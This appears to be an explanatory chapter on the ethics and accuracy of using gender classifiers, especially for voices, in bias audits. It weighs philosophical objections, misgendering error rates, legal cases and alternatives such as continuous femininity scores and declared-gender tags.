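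In *Whose Voice Speaks Volumes?*, Gay and Combei (2024) found a much larger age effect with a simpler neural network. The network was 90% accurate overall, but its accuracy across seven age groups ranged from 64% to 88%. Because 90% is higher than the result for any age group, it can't be their average and must come from a different test. The range across age groups still shows that a single accuracy figure can hide large differences.

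Recording equipment also affects a classifier's accuracy. In *Voice analytics in the wild*, accuracy was 96.8% with the best recording device and 86.8% with a smartphone, although the participants were similar and the labels were the same. An auditor should therefore test a classifier on recordings like those in the audit.

### Claims that a classifier's output can support

The table assumes a two-category classifier that its developers have tested mainly on cisgender adults.

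| Claim | Does the output support it? | Reason, or evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| This clip resembles clips labelled "female" in training | Yes | The score measures this directly |
| Listeners would probably hear this speaker as a woman | Often | A check against listeners who share the speaker's language, using similar recordings |
| About 40% of the speakers in a large dataset are women | Roughly | Error rates for women and men of each age; totals by sex and by identity will usually be close |
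| This speaker was recorded female at birth | As a guess | Usually right for cisgender speakers, unreliable for transgender speakers |
| This speaker identifies as a woman | As a guess | The speaker's own answer |
| This speaker is transgender or nonbinary | No | The model has no such output, and similar voices can belong to people with different identities |
| The classifier works for transgender speakers because it is 99% accurate | No | A separate error rate for transgender speakers |
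| A dictation program treats transgender and cisgender speakers equally | No | Labels that identify both groups |

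## Deciding whether a machine may assign the label: ethical objections and replies

Many researchers think an auditor shouldn't use a classifier to label voices as male or female. They object even though a classifier could label thousands of recordings in an afternoon, and its labels would match how listeners hear most speakers, which is what some audits need. These researchers have written mostly about photographs of faces, but most of their arguments apply to voices too.

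### Who has authority over a person's gender

One argument applies even to a classifier that never makes a mistake. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, wrote that a system can't include transgender people while defining their gender without their consent, and called the idea "a contradiction in terms." In steps, the argument is:

1. People have authority over their own gender. If someone sincerely says she is a woman, her word overrides what others think.
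2. A gender classifier assigns people a gender without asking them.
3. Assigning it treats their gender as something an outsider can settle.
4. The classifier therefore wrongs them, even when it gives the label they would have chosen.

One argument against machine labelling is that assigning someone a gender without asking wrongs them, even if the label is correct. Similarly, a man who fills in his wife's ballot without asking wrongs her even if he picks her favourite candidate, though a pollster who estimates her vote from her postcode does not. The argument is strong when an organisation treats the label as the final word on someone's gender, like the ballot, but weaker when the label is only an estimate, like the poll.

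Philosophers who accept step 1 disagree about what the authority consists of. On the epistemic version, people know their own gender better than anyone else does. *Gender as a Self-Conferred Identity* (Rea, 2022) defines the ethical version as the view that it is wrong to attribute a gender to someone that differs from the one they attribute to themselves. The philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher defends only the ethical version. According to Transgender Map's *Talia Mae Bettcher*, she argues that among trans people "she is a woman" works like "she is sad", which we normally take a person's word for, rather than like "she is tall", which we can check with a tape measure. For Bettcher, people who state their gender are also saying who they are and taking responsibility for it.

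Rea's definition forbids attributing a *different* gender, so a correct label doesn't breach it. A critic can reach step 4 only by also claiming that presuming to know someone's gender is disrespectful in itself. Dong and Wang claim this, arguing that even an accurate prediction assumes gender is something others can predict, which disregards the person's own account. But people make the same assumption whenever they call a stranger "he" or "she", so a critic must either object to that as well or explain why a machine is worse.

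*The Negotiative Theory of Gender Identity and the Limits of First-Person Authority* (2017) objects that the epistemic version of first-person authority overestimates how reliably people know themselves. Some philosophers find the ethical version too weak, because someone could politely go along with a person's account while privately believing it false.

Other philosophers reject step 1. Alex Byrne argues in *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020) that they are, partly because we would expect English to have a word for adult human females and "woman" is the only candidate. Kathleen Stock, in *Material Girls* (2021), also defines women by sex. She treats the statement that a trans woman is a woman as a fiction that people may choose to take part in but should not have to. If Byrne and Stock are right, Bea, the invented transgender woman from earlier, could be mistaken about being a woman,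 as she could be about her height. A machine that labelled her "male" would not be overriding any special authority of hers.

Bettcher answers that "woman" has more than one meaning, and that the meaning trans communities use deserves respect even if most people use another. Byrne could reply that a label using the majority's meaning is then at least true. They disagree about which meaning a label should use, and a voice recording can't resolve that disagreement.

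Rejecting first-person authority, as Byrne and Stock do, removes one objection to voice classifiers but leaves the objections about errors and exposure. A classifier that labels Anna "male" because her voice is low is wrong by their definition too, and so is one that labels Bea "female" after voice coaching. A correct label can also expose a fact about someone's body that is private, as a pregnancy is.

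Some developers say that their systems report only sex or only perceived gender. That changes the argument:

| What the system claims to report | Does the person have special authority over it? | What remains of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | Yes, if one accepts first-person authority | All of it |
| Sex recorded at birth | No, because a record can settle it | The label may reveal something the person keeps private |
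| How listeners perceive the voice | No, because speakers can be wrong about how they sound to strangers | Others may treat the label as the person's gender |

Sanchez and colleagues warn that a system good at detecting sex at birth would, in the worst case, be "a machine for 'outing'" transgender people. This serious objection concerns privacy rather than a machine's authority to assign the label. A perceived-gender label can be useful to the person it describes. Dong and Wang mention transgender people who run gender classifiers on themselves to find out whether they pass, meaning whether others would see them as the gender they identify with. The two still consider such labels insulting in other settings, because telling a woman that she doesn't look like one is hurtful even if it accurately describes how strangers see her.

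Keyes condemns systems that define gender without consent, so the argument doesn't apply to people who choose to test themselves. But consent seldom justifies machine labeling in an audit, because an auditor who can ask speakers for permission to classify their voices can usually ask for their gender as well.

### Errors that fall mostly on transgender people

A second objection is that classifiers misgender transgender people more often than others. Misgendering hurts people, and many transgender people already experience it every day, so using a classifier adds to a harm that falls mostly on one group. Keyes anticipates the reply that transgender people are few and every algorithm makes some errors, and answers that errors concentrated on one population are discrimination.

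*Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) reports telephone interviews with 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology. The interviewers described uses of automatic gender recognition in marketing, security and robotics, and asked the interviewees how they would feel if a machine got their gender wrong. Seven thought it would be worse than if a person did, three thought it would be about the same, and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven pointed out that "people you can correct", while others said a computer's classification would seem more objective and so hurt more. One who thought it would be better said they would conclude that the machine was stupid. None of the 13 could think of a benefit to the people using the technology.

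The interviews show what people object to, but thirteen are too few to show how common these views are. Most of the reasons depend on the person learning the label or somebody acting on it. The interviewers didn't give bias audits as an example, and people might feel differently about a label used only to calculate an average.

Hamidi and colleagues also cite a survey of transgender Americans in which 41% had attempted suicide, rising to 56% among those whose coworkers regularly misgendered them. The difference suggests that the people most exposed to misgendering are already vulnerable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of misgendering, because coworkers who misgender someone may mistreat them in other ways too.

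A study from 2019 measured how unevenly the errors fell. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker took photographs that Instagram users had posted with hashtags describing their gender, and ran them through four commercial face analysis services. *Fairness through Feedback* reproduces the shares that each service labelled correctly, which give these error rates, in per cent:

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
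|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| #man | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| #transwoman | 9.4 | 22.6 | 5.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| #transman | 38.3 | 24.0 | 28.6 | 27.2 | 29.5 |

On average, the services mislabelled photographs tagged #transman about twelve times as often as those tagged #man. They could not label any nonbinary person correctly, because they offered only "male" and "female". People who use the #transman hashtag may differ from other trans men, for example by being earlier in their transition, so the exact rates may not apply to trans men in general. But sampling is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which was at least 22 percentage points for every service.

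These figures are dated, and some companies have since withdrawn gender labels, but more recent evidence on voice doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. Listeners in the 2024 French study described earlier heard transgender women in voice therapy as male about half the time. A classifier that agreed with those listeners would misgender the women just as often.

Developers could answer the objection about misclassification by making classifiers more accurate. Keyes accepts that developers have built systems whose training data includes transgender people, but doubts that any list of categories could cover every nonbinary identity. Better accuracy for transgender men and women would still reduce the harm to them, so this objection, unlike the argument from authority, gets weaker as the technology improves.

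Letting people correct the machine would also help. *Fairness through Feedback* notes that a person who misgenders someone can apologise and change, so it proposes letting users correct a classifier's output. This could work for a robot or an app that shows its guess, but not for a billboard that chooses an advertisement as someone walks past, or for an audit of old recordings whose speakers never hear about it.

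An auditor could answer that a label nobody sees doesn't hurt anyone's feelings. This is a good reply to the evidence in the interviews, provided the label stays hidden. It doesn't answer the objection that presuming to assign a gender is wrong in itself.

### What two-value labels do to people and norms

A column that allows only "male" and "female" can't correctly record nonbinary people. Critics argue that people who rely on the column then plan as though nonbinary people didn't exist, and that software makes narrow ideas about men and women harder to change.

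Keyes read 58 papers about gender recognition from faces, published between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having two categories, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable and 60.3% treated it as physical. In one, the researchers wrote of an image labelled female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes also read 12 papers that used the technology for other research, mostly on social networks, and none of them mentioned transgender people.

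Keyes imagines an architect who installs gender recognition at a building's bathroom doors. The software has no setting for a room that anyone can use, so the architect has a reason not to include such a room. A tool that gives researchers only two groups to compare could steer them in the same way. The papers are consistent with this account but don't prove it, since researchers who already thought in two categories may have picked a tool that suited them.

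Dong and Wang compare how software and conversation affect gender norms. Two people who disagree about whether someone looks feminine can argue, and over many such arguments a society's idea of femininity can change. A classifier applies the same boundary to everybody until its developer updates it. Transgender people who use one to check whether they pass have to adapt to that boundary. Two of Hamidi's interviewees expected people to internalize the machine's standards. The effect is plausible, but the support for it is theory and a few people's expectations, which can't show how much a classifier changes norms beyond what films, families and forms already do.

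People who hold that there are exactly two sexes can answer the charge of erasure by saying that if a column records sex, two values leave nobody out. That may be a good defence of a birth-record field, but it doesn't make the column a record of gender identity, and Casey's absence still matters to anyone studying how a product treats nonbinary people.

Adding a third option to a gender classifier is harder than adding one to a form. Dong and Wang describe a film study whose software applied the label "androgynous" when several genders were on screen or when the model was uncertain, neither of which meant that a nonbinary person was in the scene.

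A better reply to the worry about norms is that nobody can measure a stereotype without describing it. To report that an image generator draws most doctors as men and most nurses as women, a researcher needs some idea of what "looks like a man" means. Saying "perceived as men" at least makes clear that the researcher is describing how viewers see the pictures, not how men ought to look.

### Surveillance and exposure

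An auditor may want only totals, but the software that produces them also labels each person, and someone else could act on those labels. People for whom disclosure is dangerous are the most likely to suffer. On this argument, even careful research helps build a tool for tracking and excluding them.

Sasha Costanza-Chock's book *Design Justice* (2020), which Dong and Wang cite, describes body scanning at American airports. Before a passenger entered the scanner, a security officer pressed a button for male or female, judging by appearance. The scanner compared the passenger's body with a model for that choice and highlighted anything unusual. It flagged Costanza-Chock's groin if the officer pressed "female" and chest if the officer pressed "male", so a search followed either way. In 2022, the Transportation Security Administration announced new software that wouldn't need the officer's choice.

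An officer, not the machine, supplied the gender in this case, and the problem was that the alarm depended on it. Removing the label from the process could have spared Costanza-Chock a search, but making it more accurate would not have.

Other systems have assigned gender themselves. In 2019, some ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition to give women a discount for International Women's Day, as VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* reports. A woman the machine classified as a man would have had to pay full price or argue about her gender at the station. Keyes found papers proposing software at bathroom doors that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender entered. The operator might then ask for identity documents or call the police.

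The Australian case *Tickle v Giggle* concerned Giggle for Girls, a women-only social app that used AI software to check whether the face in each user's selfie looked female. Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman whose Queensland birth certificate records her as female, joined in February 2021. According to Equality Australia's *Giggle v Tickle case summary* (2026), the app's owner, Sall Grover, reviewed the photograph herself that September and removed Tickle's access. Equality Australia intervened in the appeal and supports the outcome.

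In August 2024, a judge found that the company and Grover had indirectly discriminated against Tickle and awarded her A$10,000. Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026, the Federal Court of Australia found that removing Tickle because of how she looked in the selfie and refusing to let her back in were both direct discrimination, and it raised the award to A$20,000 (court summary of *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, 2026). The High Court refused permission for a further appeal on 10 September 2026, which ended the case (Watson, 2026, *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*).

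IBTimes UK's *Female-Only App Founder Launches New Court Fight After Trans Inclusion Ruling* quotes Grover as saying that the ruling "disregards biological reality" and that women and girls should have access to services based on sex. People who share her view point out that a female-only service needs a way to check who joins. The Federal Court didn't decide whether the app promoted equality between men and women, because it held that this would not be a defence to a claim about gender identity. The company didn't rely on the general exemptions in the Act.

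The legal commentator Neil Foster disagrees with the ruling. In *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), on his blog Law and Religion Australia, he explains that a refusal to hear an appeal is not a binding precedent. The High Court commented only on the rule about special measures for equality, so it could still consider what "sex" means in the Act in a later case. For now, the Federal Court's decision binds its individual judges.

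The case is an awkward example of machine misgendering because, as the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Not a giggling matter* notes, the AI admitted Tickle and a human review led to her removal. The software's answer matched her identity and her birth certificate, and was wrong only by Grover's standard. People on both sides therefore have a reason not to rely on such a check. The courts did not rule on whether companies may run gender classifiers.

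The case shows how a quick check can lead to lasting exposure. The company still had the selfie seven months later, when Grover looked at it. The court also held that someone can discriminate against a transgender person on the basis of appearance without knowing that the person is transgender. An Australian service whose software turned away people who "looked male" might therefore face a similar claim, unless an exemption applied. Equality Australia reads the judgment as also protecting cisgender women with a masculine appearance, so a voice check that rejected Anna could also be a problem.

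An auditor can reduce these risks by publishing only totals and deleting the recordings and individual labels afterwards. Since anyone can already download a gender classifier, one more audit adds little to what a hostile company or government could do. But this argument fails if the auditor develops and publishes a better classifier.

Asking people can expose them too. In September 2026, a tribunal in New South Wales awarded A$35,000 to a transgender health worker who had applied for a new post. A routine check had required the worker to reveal former names to someone who would sit on the interview panel. Foster thinks the tribunal was wrong about the law, but the worker's fear of being outed is easy to understand. People asked a well-designed question can decline to answer, an option a classifier doesn't give them, and their answers go to someone who has no power over them.

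### What goes unmeasured without labels

Refusing to predict gender also has a downside for women. An organisation can't find out whether it treats women worse than men without knowing, at least roughly, who the women are, and sometimes it can't ask. Dong and Wang note that US law often prevents financial institutions and some government agencies from collecting sex or race, and that people may not want to give such details to institutions they distrust. If auditors never use predictions, some discrimination against women will go unnoticed.

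American regulators have faced this problem with race. In 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wanted to know whether car lenders treated borrowers differently by race, but it had no record of the borrowers' race. It estimated race from surnames and addresses, and found disparities. Companies and politicians who wanted to limit the agency's powers attacked the statistics. Dong and Wang worry that claiming such estimates are always invalid would help organisations that don't want to be checked.

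A duty to look for discrimination doesn't always require predicting people's gender. An auditor can send a hiring tool identical applications under women's and men's names, as in the Emma and James example. A speech company can pay volunteers to record themselves and ask them their gender. New York City's rules for hiring tools forbid auditors to guess missing answers. The case for prediction is strongest when researchers can neither ask people nor run an experiment, as with recordings whose speakers nobody can trace.

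### Dong and Wang's answer

In August 2026, Dong and Wang agreed with critics that predicting gender is always wrong to some degree, but argued that a measurement based on predictions can still be accurate. They think critics and practitioners misunderstand each other because "wrong" can mean either unethical or inaccurate.

Dong and Wang call the ethical question legitimacy. A prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which includes having others recognise it. Nobody should use an illegitimate prediction as evidence against the person's own account, but making one can still be permissible if the restriction is justified. Dong and Wang borrow this distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who holds that restricting, or infringing, a right always needs a justification and violates the right only if it has none. For example, breaking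 a window to rescue a child from a burning house infringes the owner's rights without violating them.

Validity, or accuracy, is separate from the right to assign a label. Dong and Wang imagine an algorithm that correctly identifies the people an oppressive state wants to mistreat. The algorithm is valid but has no legitimate authority. Conversely, an audit that relies on labels nobody had the right to assign can still correctly find that a company rejects more women.

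Their argument also relies on Julia Serano's distinction between traditional and oppositional sexism. Traditional sexism favours men and masculinity over women and femininity, while oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people. Traditional sexism often depends on how others perceive someone, so predictions of perceived gender can help measure it. Those predictions usually fail to capture oppositional sexism, and making them is itself an example of oppositional sexism.

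Dong and Wang give the everyday example of a woman who walks into a computer science conference, sees almost only men, and may feel out of place. They think her impression is evidence about the field, even if she is wrong about a particular person. But it doesn't entitle her to tell anyone there what their gender is.

They reserve the term "gender imputation" for predictions that auditors use to describe an existing process, with conclusions about groups or institutions instead of individuals. Even then, they would allow it only under demanding conditions:

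- The audit must bring a benefit that other reasonable methods can't, such as asking people or linking to records where people stated their own gender. Measuring a disparity counts for little if nobody will act on the result.
- The label must describe one narrow thing, such as the gender a recruiter perceives from a résumé, and the training labels should come from people who make that judgement.
- The inputs must be relevant. Dong and Wang advise against biometric data such as facial measurements and prefer cues that people have more control over, such as clothing. They cite work in which background colours helped to predict gender even after researchers had removed the person from the image.
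- Auditors must report results for groups only, and should check them against self-reported data where they can.
- The work must do as little harm as possible, which counts against making predictions about vulnerable groups or justifying new surveillance systems.

Dong and Wang work through three examples, which show how much depends on the setting:

| Use | Ethical concern | A more valid approach |
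|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in AI-generated images | No real person to misgender, but the labels still reinforce norms | Report perceived gender, the only kind such images have |
| Screen time of men and women in films | Real actors, labelled from their faces frame by frame | Identify the actors and consult their biographies or character descriptions |
| Gender of authors or applicants, from names | Real people who can't contest the label | Claim only the gender that suitable readers perceive from the written name |

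Voice is a difficult case for these conditions because the sound of a voice is both the relevant input to a dictation program and biometric data, which Dong and Wang want auditors to avoid. Their first condition will often resolve the difficulty. A company that suspects its program mistranscribes high voices can measure pitch and ask recruited speakers about their gender. It would need a voice classifier only for recordings that it can't replace and whose speakers it can't contact.

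### Attacks from both sides

Someone who agrees with Keyes may think that Dong and Wang concede too much. They define imputation by its purpose, but acknowledge that people can use the same software for other purposes. Their example is the method for estimating race from surnames and addresses, which health researchers developed and advertisers can use to target individuals. An auditor can promise to delete the labels but can't control what others do with a published model.

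The harm also falls mainly on transgender and nonbinary people, while women as a group gain from an audit of traditional sexism. Dong and Wang can reply that transgender women face traditional sexism too, so Bea may benefit from an audit that counts her as someone recruiters perceive as a woman. Casey has much less to gain. Because auditors judge for themselves whether an alternative is "reasonable", they may be tempted to find that asking people is too expensive. Review by someone with no stake in the project would be a sensible safeguard.

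One suggestion for films is to recognise each actor and look up a biography. This avoids guessing gender from a face, but it requires software that identifies people by name. That matters little for film stars, but using the same approach on ordinary people in public videos would reduce the risk of misgendering by increasing surveillance.

Someone who agrees with Byrne or Stock that "woman" means an adult human female can reject Dong and Wang's standard of legitimacy itself. Dong and Wang say openly that they chose it to fit a trans-inclusive idea of justice, and that it must allow for condemning practices most people accept. For this critic, estimating how many customers are women intrudes no more on their self-determination than estimating how many are over 60. The critic could still accept the conditions about privacy and accuracy, for reasons unrelated to gender identity.

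A prediction fails the standard if it restricts people's ability to determine their gender, but even someone who accepts this may doubt that every prediction does so. A doctor who exists only in a picture has no gender to determine, and a label that an auditor deletes after adding up the totals hardly restricts anyone. Dong and Wang answer that such labels still reinforce the norms and categories that limit real people. But a newspaper report on women's pay may do that too. If "illegitimate" covers so much, auditors can't use it to decide which predictions to avoid and have to rely on the conditions instead.

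A small charity or a journalist may not be able to afford to meet those conditions, which involve surveying recruiters and collecting self-reported data for comparison, and might then drop the audit. A critic who cares most about discrimination against women could say that a rough estimate is better than none. That depends on how rough it is. Dong and Wang show that a measurement built on predicted labels can be valid, but they don't show that any particular one is, and a bad estimate could clear a company that discriminates.

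## Using something other than two categories

Many objections to gender classifiers are about limiting the output to "male" or "female". An auditor who drops that restriction has several options, and each records something different.

| Option | What it records | Main cost | Whom it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More categories | The answer a person picks from a longer list | Very small groups | People who fit two answers or none |
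| A continuous score | How feminine or masculine a voice sounds | A panel of listeners | People who don't sound like the gender they identify with |
| Pitch and resonance | The sound itself | Careful measurement | People whom a system treats differently for reasons other than sound |
| A declared gender | The gender a person wants the system to use | Asking, and redesigning the system | People whose gender isn't on offer |
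| A guess the person can correct | The machine's label, unless the person changes it | Showing everyone a guess | People who don't notice it or don't want to answer |
| No label | Nothing | No comparison between groups | Anyone harmed by a disparity that nobody measures |

### More categories

Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech from volunteers, used to offer three answers under "gender": male, female and other. Sanchez and colleagues describe its 2021 English release as allowing only two, but Mozilla's own account includes "other", and in statistics from Common Voice (2022), about 2% of that year's English clips, or roughly 41,000, are in that category.

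An "other" group is hard to interpret because it could include nonbinary people, intersex people, transgender people who thought that "male" and "female" referred to sex, and people who didn't like the question. Their voices may have nothing in common. If a dictation program gets 8% of words wrong for a nonbinary speaker with a deep voice and 14% for another with a high voice, the group's average of 11% doesn't match either speaker's error rate.

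*Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) compared errors for Common Voice's "other" speakers with errors for men, using two speech recognition systems. Positive numbers mean that the system worked better for men:

| System | Catalan | German | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 4.7 | 37.2 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 5.2 |
| Seamless | 52.8 | 17.2 | 38.7 | 11.4 | −0.5 |

Sheppard and colleagues summarise this study as finding that every model did significantly worse for the "other" group, but the table shows no gap for Whisper in English. The groups contained between 8 and 86 speakers depending on the language, too few for firm conclusions, and the paper calls the comparison exploratory. A larger group would give more stable results but still wouldn't show which of its members the systems misheard.

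In January 2024, Mozilla Foundation's *Expanding Gender options on Common Voice* announced a longer list of options: "Female/Feminine", "Male/Masculine", "Intersex", "Transgender", "Non-binary" and "Don't wish to say". Mozilla renamed the field "Sex or Gender". It carried over existing "male" and "female" answers to the new labels but reset "other" to no information, because it didn't want to assume why people had chosen it.

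That was a fair reason, but the change erased most of what the dataset had recorded about these speakers. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 11 transgender and 17 nonbinary speakers among the 99,724 in its English collection. Together they recorded 557 clips, compared with about 41,000 clips labeled "other" in 2022. Some of the earlier clips may have come from a few very active volunteers, but few people seem to have gone back to their profiles to choose a new label. The 2026 table has no row for intersex speakers.

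Bea, a transgender woman, also has to choose between "Female/Feminine" and "Transgender" on the new list. Mozilla says the tags don't exclude one another, but a volunteer can select only one. Sheppard and colleagues point out that listing "transgender" separately could imply that transgender women are not women. As with the National Academies' gender question, an auditor who sees only "transgender" can't tell that Bea is a woman.

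Casual Conversations v2, a speech dataset from Meta, avoids this problem with five categories: cis man, cis woman, transgender man, transgender woman and nonbinary. An auditor can count transgender women as women when comparing gender identities and as male when comparing sexes. Casey's sex at birth would still be unknown, because "nonbinary" doesn't reveal it. About 80 of the 5,567 speakers chose one of the last three categories.

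When people describe themselves in their own words, everyone can give an answer. Speakers in one collection of 20 masculine voices did this, and some combined "trans", "nonbinary" and "masculine" in a single description. But the auditor still has to sort these descriptions into categories before calculating error rates. A better form also doesn't bring in more people from outside the two usual categories. An Edinburgh collection with a free-text box had 122 speakers, and only one gave a gender other than man or woman.

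Extra categories help less when listeners supply the labels. In *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous?*, De Cet, Hope and Torre (2026) asked 18 nonbinary Americans to label four synthetic voices, without telling them that all four were based on nonbinary speakers. Of the 72 labels, 39 went beyond male and female. The most common were "nonbinary" (nine) and "any gender" (seven). The other 33 used only male or female terms, even though these listeners were probably more open to other answers than most people.

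De Cet and colleagues recommend "nonbinary" or "queer" for synthetic voices designed to represent those communities, and accept "ambiguous" where the aim is only to make gender less noticeable, as in some experiments. "Ambiguous" is also safer for recordings of real people, because it describes how listeners react to the voice, while "nonbinary" would be a guess about the speaker's identity.

### A continuous score

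The French *Voice Passing* study, which asked 57 listeners about 41 voices, turned their answers into a "voice femininity percentage":

femininity percentage = 100 × ("female" answers + half of the "don't know" answers) ÷ all answers

Suppose the same 57 people heard Anna, the cisgender woman with a low voice, and 20 said "female", 31 said "male" and 6 didn't know. Her score would be 100 × (20 + 3) ÷ 57, or about 40%, whereas a majority vote would record her only as "male".

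Listeners took 6.2 seconds on average to judge the transgender women in the study, compared with 3.4 seconds for cisgender women and 3.7 for cisgender men. They were slowest with voices that scored near 50%, so scores in the middle of the scale seem to reflect real difficulty in judging the voice.

Doukhan and colleagues built software that can predict the score by averaging its results over overlapping stretches of about 1.5 seconds, which avoids the expense of assembling a panel for every new recording. They made it for transgender people who are training their voices and for their therapists. If a patient's score rises from 20% to 45%, a two-value label would not show that progress.

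A score can also reveal a problem that two categories hide. Suppose that 200 people read the same text to a dictation program, with these invented results:

| Femininity percentage | Speakers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 80 | 8% |
| 21–50 | 20 | 16% |
| 51–80 | 20 | 16% |
| 81–100 | 80 | 8% |

An auditor who labelled everyone above 50% "female" and everyone else "male" would find an error rate of 9.6% in both groups and report no disparity, even though the program makes twice as many mistakes for people whose voices are hard to classify.

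The percentage still measures perceived gender. Casey might score 3%, which would accurately describe how strangers hear Casey but not how Casey identifies. The score also depends on who is listening. Men and women on the French panel gave similar answers, but only two of the 57 listeners reported another gender or kept theirs private. De Cet and colleagues cite earlier work in which cisgender listeners tended to make quick binary judgments, while listeners with other gender identities were more likely to reconsider. The French study included no transgender men and no speakers who identified as nonbinary, so nobody knows how well its software would predict their scores.

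Auditors can calculate a score without any listeners. *Voice or Stereotype?* averages pitch, resonance and the raw outputs of two gender classifiers. It uses the raw outputs because the classifiers' probabilities cluster near 0% and 100% for voices that clearly sound male or female, which hides small differences. This method is inexpensive and can detect a slight shift in a voice, but it gives the four measures equal weight, which listeners may not do.

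Even a good panel of listeners may hear differences that a single scale can't record. AIP's *Multidimensional listener perception of speaker gender reflects spectrum of gender diversity* (2024) describes an experiment in which Brandon Merritt and colleagues recorded cisgender, transgender, nonbinary and agender speakers (agender people have no gender identity). The team suspected that earlier studies had shaped their results by offering listeners only "man", "woman" or "don't know", so it let listeners sort the recordings into their own groups, by general similarity and by gender identity.

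The listeners' groups differed along two dimensions. One ran from low to high frequencies and closely matched ratings of masculinity and femininity. The other, which Merritt's team called "gender prototypicality", separated voices with extreme pitch and resonance from voices in between. A voice with medium pitch and medium resonance and a voice with very low pitch and very high resonance might both score 50% on a scale of femininity, but they would sound quite different.

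An auditor can recover part of the second dimension by calculating how far each score is from 50%. Part of that dimension may come from the statistical method, because some methods bend a single scale into a curve when they turn similarity judgments into a map. An auditor who keeps pitch and resonance in separate columns doesn't have to decide how much of it came from the method.

### Pitch and resonance

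An auditor who sorts recordings by pitch and resonance doesn't have to ask anyone about gender and can't misgender anybody. In the earlier dictation example, pitch accounted for the whole gap between women and men.

The auditor's choice of which features to measure matters. Among the transgender women in the French study, pitch alone accounted for 49% of the variation in how feminine a voice sounded to listeners, and estimated vocal tract length for only 6%. A machine may rely on different features from a person, as *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) found with speech translation. "I have become a student" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender in English, but an Italian translation has to use "diventata" for a woman or "diventato" for a man.

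Conti and colleagues hid small ranges of time and frequency in each recording to see which ones affected the choice between the two forms. Hiding the most influential 1% to 20% of a recording reversed the choice in 37% to 47% of cases. In those cases, the model that got speakers' gender right more often depended more on the two lowest resonances than on pitch. It also used the sound of first-person pronouns such as "I", which link the gendered word to the speaker. An auditor who measured only pitch would have missed much of what the model used.

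Reporting only measurements can also hide a social pattern. The same model chose the correct form for 91% to 94% of masculine words and 77% to 81% of feminine ones. A reader who learned only that "errors are more common for voices with higher resonances" wouldn't know that the program was describing women as men. The reader also wouldn't learn one likely reason, which is that masculine forms made up about 70% of the relevant words in the training data.

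### A declared gender that overrides the voice

A translation program doesn't have to infer a speaker's gender if the speaker can state it. In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) labelled 2,294 TED speakers as "she" or "he" based on the pronouns in their TED profiles. They stress that this label records the gendered words a person accepts and may not match the person's gender identity.

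They built two kinds of system for translating English speech into Italian and French. One received a female or male tag along with the audio. The other had two models, one given extra training on women's talks and one on men's, and the tag determined which model was used.

To find out whether the tag could override the voice, Gaido and colleagues gave each speaker the wrong one. This was a substitute for testing people whose voices don't match their stated gender, because the talks included hardly any. The table shows how often gendered words followed the tag, in per cent:

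| System | Female tag, woman's voice | Female tag, man's voice | Male tag, man's voice | Male tag, woman's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag added to audio, Italian | 69.8 | 45.8 | 63.7 | 38.2 |
| Tag added to audio, French | 65.8 | 45.1 | 75.0 | 55.8 |
| Separate models, Italian | 79.8 | 64.6 | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| Separate models, French | 79.3 | 59.7 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

When the voice and the tag conflicted, the system with an added tag often followed the voice. The separate models did much better. With a male tag, they used masculine forms about 94% of the time, whoever was speaking. Gaido and colleagues conclude that these models rely only on the declared gender, but that overstates the results for the female tag, which worked 15 to 20 percentage points less often with men's voices than with women's. The results for men's and women's voices come from different sentences, but this is unlikely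 to explain such a large gap.

Even if Bea had declared herself a woman before her voice coaching, the program would still have described her as a man more than a third of the time. That would have been a big improvement, because without a tag the basic system used feminine forms only about 20% of the time for men's voices and about a third of the time for women's. Its training had biased it toward masculine forms, which helps to explain why the male tag worked so well.

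These figures cover only the words that the systems translated with the same term as a reference translation, about 54% to 62% of the total. Casey would have had no suitable tag. Gaido and colleagues found a few speakers who used "they" but left them out of training, partly because the French and Italian reference translations had no gender-neutral forms for them.

Developers could instead try to make programs better at inferring gender from the voice. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) reports that models that represent vocal gender differences translate speakers' gender more accurately. It does not recommend this practice, because the inferred gender may not match the speaker's identity. Declaring a gender is more reliable for speakers whose identity would not match, and an auditor can check that it works by repeating the experiment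 with mismatched tags.

### A guess that the user can correct

The 2025 proposal *Fairness through Feedback* would keep the classifier but give the person the last word. It works as follows:

1. The software analyses a photograph of the user's face and displays a label.
2. The user has five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary".
3. If the user types one of these, it replaces the machine's label, and nothing can overrule it.
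4. If the user types nothing, or something the software doesn't recognise, the machine's label stands.

Camilla Quaresmini and Giacomo Zanotti proposed a gender classifier that users can correct. Users can also agree to let developers train later versions on their photographs and corrections. The first training set is labelled only "male" and "female", so the classifier initially gets every nonbinary person wrong. Quaresmini and Zanotti had built only a prototype for faces, for internal use. A telephone service could do something similar by telling callers which gender it had assumed and waiting for them to confirm or correct it.

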